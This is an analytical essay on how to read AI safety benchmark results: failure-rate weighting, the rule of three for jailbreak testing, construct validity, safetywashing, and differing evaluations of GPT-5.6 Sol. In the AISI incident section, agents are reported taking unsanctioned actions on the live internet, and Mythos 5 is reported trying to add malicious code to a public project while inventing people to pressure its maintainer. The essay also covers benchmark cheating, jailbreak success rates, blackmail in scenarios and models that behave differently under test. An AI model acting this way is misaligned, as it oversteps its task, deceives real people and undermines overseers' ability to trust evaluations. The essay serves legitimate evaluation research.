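Even when results are complete and in the same units, combining them into one score requires choosing weights. Suppose one hypothetical agent cheats in 1% of runs and falls for prompt injection in 10% of cases, while another cheats in 8% and falls for it in 2%. With equal weights, the second agent has the lower average failure rate, 5% against 5.5%. If cheating gets more than about 53% of the weight, the first agent ranks higher. A company whose agent writes software from trusted files has good reason to care more about cheating, while one whose agent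 reads email from strangers has good reason to prefer the second agent.

Two tests of the same failure can also define it differently. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, another benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, which counts shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Neither figure is a general rate of cheating, because the rate depends partly on the test, as with METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

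An agent can also get low rates on both kinds of test by doing very little. An agent that gives up on every task never cheats, and one that refuses to open web pages can't follow instructions hidden in them. Like the harmful-compliance rate, these rates need a second number beside them, in this case the share of tasks the agent completed honestly.

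## Whether a low failure rate supports a claim of safety

A reader might conclude from a system's low failure rate on a safety leaderboard that it did better on the test than its rivals, that it is safer than they are, or that it is safe enough to deploy. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It did better on this test | The same prompts, settings and grader for every system, and a gap too large to be chance |
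| It is safer than that system | In addition, evidence that the test measures the relevant kind of safety and that the order holds under the conditions of real use |
| It is safe enough to deploy | In addition, an estimate of how often it will fail in use and how much harm the failures will do, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable |

Whether a system is safe to deploy hardly depends on its rank, because the best of four systems may still be too dangerous to release and the worst may be safe enough. OpenAI based its case for launching GPT-5.6 Sol on capability thresholds and safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards that the company considers sufficient to minimise the risks.

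### No failures in 1,000 attempts

FAR.AI's researchers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among their 1,000 randomly assembled attacks. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

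(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For 1,000 attacks the bound is 0.3%, so a million more attacks from the same toolkit could include up to 3,000 that work. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 attempts are too few to show that. The bound also covers only the successes that FAR.AI's grader would catch, and the grader misses some.

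A low failure rate can still mean many failures once a system has many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold on this measure. If one model fails on 0.3% of queries and another on 0.03%, the first would get a perfect score on a 200-prompt test about 55% of the time and the second about 94%. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 3,000 times and the second about 300.

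Kaur calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a whole test without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

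The first column matches AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second matches the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. Tests of this size are good at ruling out common failures but not rare ones. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe reply one time in a million, which an evaluator who samples ten replies will almost certainly miss.

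The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others in its family. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, so the bound rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation.

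Evaluators also need to say whether they are counting prompts or replies, because users would want to know how often a reply is harmful. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five replies to each prompt. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies could therefore have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

For some tasks, an evaluator can avoid sampling by testing every case up to a certain size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a "zero-error horizon", the size up to which a model makes no mistakes, and advises using the lowest horizon found across prompt wordings in safety-critical work. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had horizons from 26 to 43 depending on the wording. This method suits problems that have a size, such as arithmetic, but not harmful requests, which can't all be listed in order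 of size.

### One failure against many passes

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is either some value or half that value, and tests the model on 520 independent prompts. The table, calculated with Kaur's formulas, shows how much seeing no failures or one failure should change the evaluator's mind. Each number is the factor by which that result multiplies the odds that the higher rate is correct, so numbers below 1 favour the lower rate.

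| Possible failure rates | Odds multiplied by, after no failures | Odds multiplied by, after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the top row, even one failure favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. In the bottom row, a result with no failures barely changes the odds of the higher rate, but one failure nearly doubles them. With 520 prompts, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures when the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

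A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of passed tests can rule out. It may also show what kind of prompt triggers that output. If a model refuses 999 harmful requests but answers the thousandth because the tester phrased it in the past tense, its developer has learned of a weakness that may well affect the other 999.

An evaluator can use the same odds to decide whether to release a system. Kaur's rule is to release it only if the chance that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm of releasing an unsafe system, is no more than the chance that it is acceptable, multiplied by the harm of a needless delay. This is the correctness threshold with "release" in place of "answer". If an unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the evaluator must be at least 100/101, or about 99%, sure that the system is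 acceptable. An evaluator who starts from even odds needs about 915 prompts without a failure to reach that level when the unsafe and acceptable failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, and about 92,000 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

Kaur, who works for the research lab of the security company APIsec, assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them. But the arithmetic is standard, and anyone can repeat it with other rates.

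### Attackers don't choose at random

The 0.3% bound applies to further attacks drawn at random from the same toolkit, but real attackers choose the attacks they expect to work. In FAR.AI's tests of the weaker models, 1.8% of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided attacks. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. Any bound calculated from the random attacks would have been far below the expert's success rate.

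Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. If only one attack in a million succeeds, someone trying attacks at random will rarely find it, but once somebody posts it online, everyone who copies it may succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the 500 expert-guided attacks. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but the rule does not apply if the expert used the results of earlier attacks to choose later ones. Kaur argues that such a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and that a second trial needs a different tester who starts from scratch.

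Surviving one campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the campaign would usually break a weak model and seldom break a strong one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Surviving it is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 prompts on an ordinary benchmark where unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones half as often. To estimate these rates, testers need to try the campaign on models they know to be weak. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks broke Grok and Gemini hundreds of times, so their failure against Sol is some evidence of its safety, but it can't show what another expert with more time would find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the result is "not a certificate of safety" and that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

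Lists of harmful requests don't represent ordinary use. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. A model could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still give users dangerous advice about their medication. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary queries, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

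### Does the test measure safety?

To claim that one system is safer than another, an evaluator needs a test with construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. In a November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The most common metric was exact match, which is better suited to checking a date than to assessing harmlessness.

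Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers have little basis for judging even the simplest claim, that one model did better than another on the test. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that companies run themselves.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to sort failures into kinds and check whether something other than the quality being tested explains them. If a model fails a test of social bias because it misread the passage, the test is partly measuring reading comprehension.

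Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem across many safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, calculated from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and measured the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

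| Safety benchmark (higher scores count as safer) | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −0.67 |
| Three tests of weapons-related knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Capability tests correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hardly distinct from them. The last row is negative because those tests score models that know less about weapons as safer.

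A score that tracks capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer people, whatever the reason. But its developer can raise that score just by training a larger model, which will probably also contain more knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

Later studies of newer models give a more mixed picture. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Rankings on capability tests mostly agreed with one another, but rankings on safety tests with the same label often didn't. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between tests were frequently close to zero or negative. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test that supplies a fifth of the HELM Safety average,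 correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Models can answer BBQ's questions incorrectly because of poor reasoning as well as bias.

The format of the test also affected how models ranked. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text replies tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a word such as "bias" may cover several separate qualities. Even so, a good score on one refusal test is weak evidence that a model will score well on another.

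Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests of agents. Among the 18 models that completed three of the tests, the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second to last on InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' runs, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. R-Judge's main score has a different flaw, since a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

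Wang and colleagues also measured how capability correlated with other results across about 20 models. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44). Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability (0.08). Adding newer models changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is stable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

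Together, these studies suggest that the original warning still applies to tests that a model can pass through knowledge or reasoning. A high capability score is a poor guide to how a model behaves under pressure or temptation.

### Different evidence about one model

Several organisations tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, under very different conditions.

| Evaluator | Conditions | What the test measures | Result for Sol |
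|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Safeguards on | Whether a user can get harmful help with a reusable jailbreak | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyber filters off, open internet access | Whether an agent can solve a hacking challenge, and what it does along the way | Two unsanctioned actions, both in one of 35 runs |
| SecureBio | Biological content filters off | How much the model can do in biology | Highly capable on every benchmark |

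The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. METR also tested Sol on long software tasks, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes misbehaviour that AISI wasn't looking for. It covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August.

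Sol took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions across all the models, but that share does not measure how often Sol took them. Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 (21%). If the runs were independent, Sol's result would be compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 15%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

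Sol's results with FAR.AI and AISI are compatible because the two tests covered different behavior. FAR.AI tested whether the model and its filters would refuse harmful requests. In AISI's runs, the agent took harmful actions that nobody had asked for while pursuing a task it had been given. A system can be good at refusing harmful requests and still overstep the limits of a legitimate one. AISI had also switched off filters that protect the public version, so its result can't show what that version would do. A government worried about terrorists using a chatbot should give more weight to FAR.AI's test, and a company about to give an agent access to its network should give more weight to AISI's.

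The set-up contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has responded by tightening its controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that tasks are solvable. It learned to make these changes from the ten runs that went wrong, and would not have learned the same from 1,000 more uneventful runs.

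### Models that recognise a test

All of these results are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts as test questions and always behaves well on those, but fails on 1% of all other prompts, including those in real use. It would fail about once in the test, a rate of 0.1%, compared with 1% in use. A clean result on the 1,000 prompts would be no stronger evidence than a clean result on 100, so the upper bound on the failure rate in use would be 3%. If the model recognised every test prompt, adding more of them would not reveal the problem.

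Kaur argues that adding prompts to a test provides little information if a model decides once how to behave when it believes it is being tested, because all its replies depend on that one decision. The same problem affects trial campaigns against known weak models, since a campaign that reliably exposes a weak model may fail against one that notices the campaign and hides its abilities.

An agent can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. If it believes a "company" is simulated, it may attack it because it thinks nobody will be hurt. AISI doesn't yet know when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. If Mythos 5 believed the software maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person, but it is still evidence of danger because the maintainer was real.

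Evaluators can look for these effects by giving a model an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same task. A large difference in results would be a reason to distrust the test score, but a small one would be less informative, since the model might have recognised both as tests.

### A floor instead of a certificate

Safety leaderboards are most useful for showing large gaps between models. FAR.AI found a gap between Grok 4.5 and Sol that chance can't plausibly explain. This supports the claim that Sol did better on the test, and the narrow safety claim that Sol is harder than Grok 4.5 to jailbreak with known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which can show improvement but not whether a rival is far ahead.

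FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Meeting it requires only defences that some developers already use. Known methods can break a model that falls short, and FAR.AI's researchers think a person could find some of them online in about fifteen minutes. A model that meets the standard may still have other weaknesses, and FAR.AI doesn't claim otherwise. Governments could require suppliers to meet it, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

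Public rankings may also push weaker developers to improve, because a low rank is embarrassing and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known remedy. But FAR.AI has not yet presented evidence that the leaderboard has led a developer to fix one.

A minimum standard can be gamed too. A developer could block the listed attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or pass by refusing far too many requests. A jailbreak standard also misses other kinds of failure. Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks but acted outside its task in one of AISI's runs, so a buyer who plans to let an agent work unsupervised would need a second standard that limits how often it exceeds its instructions.
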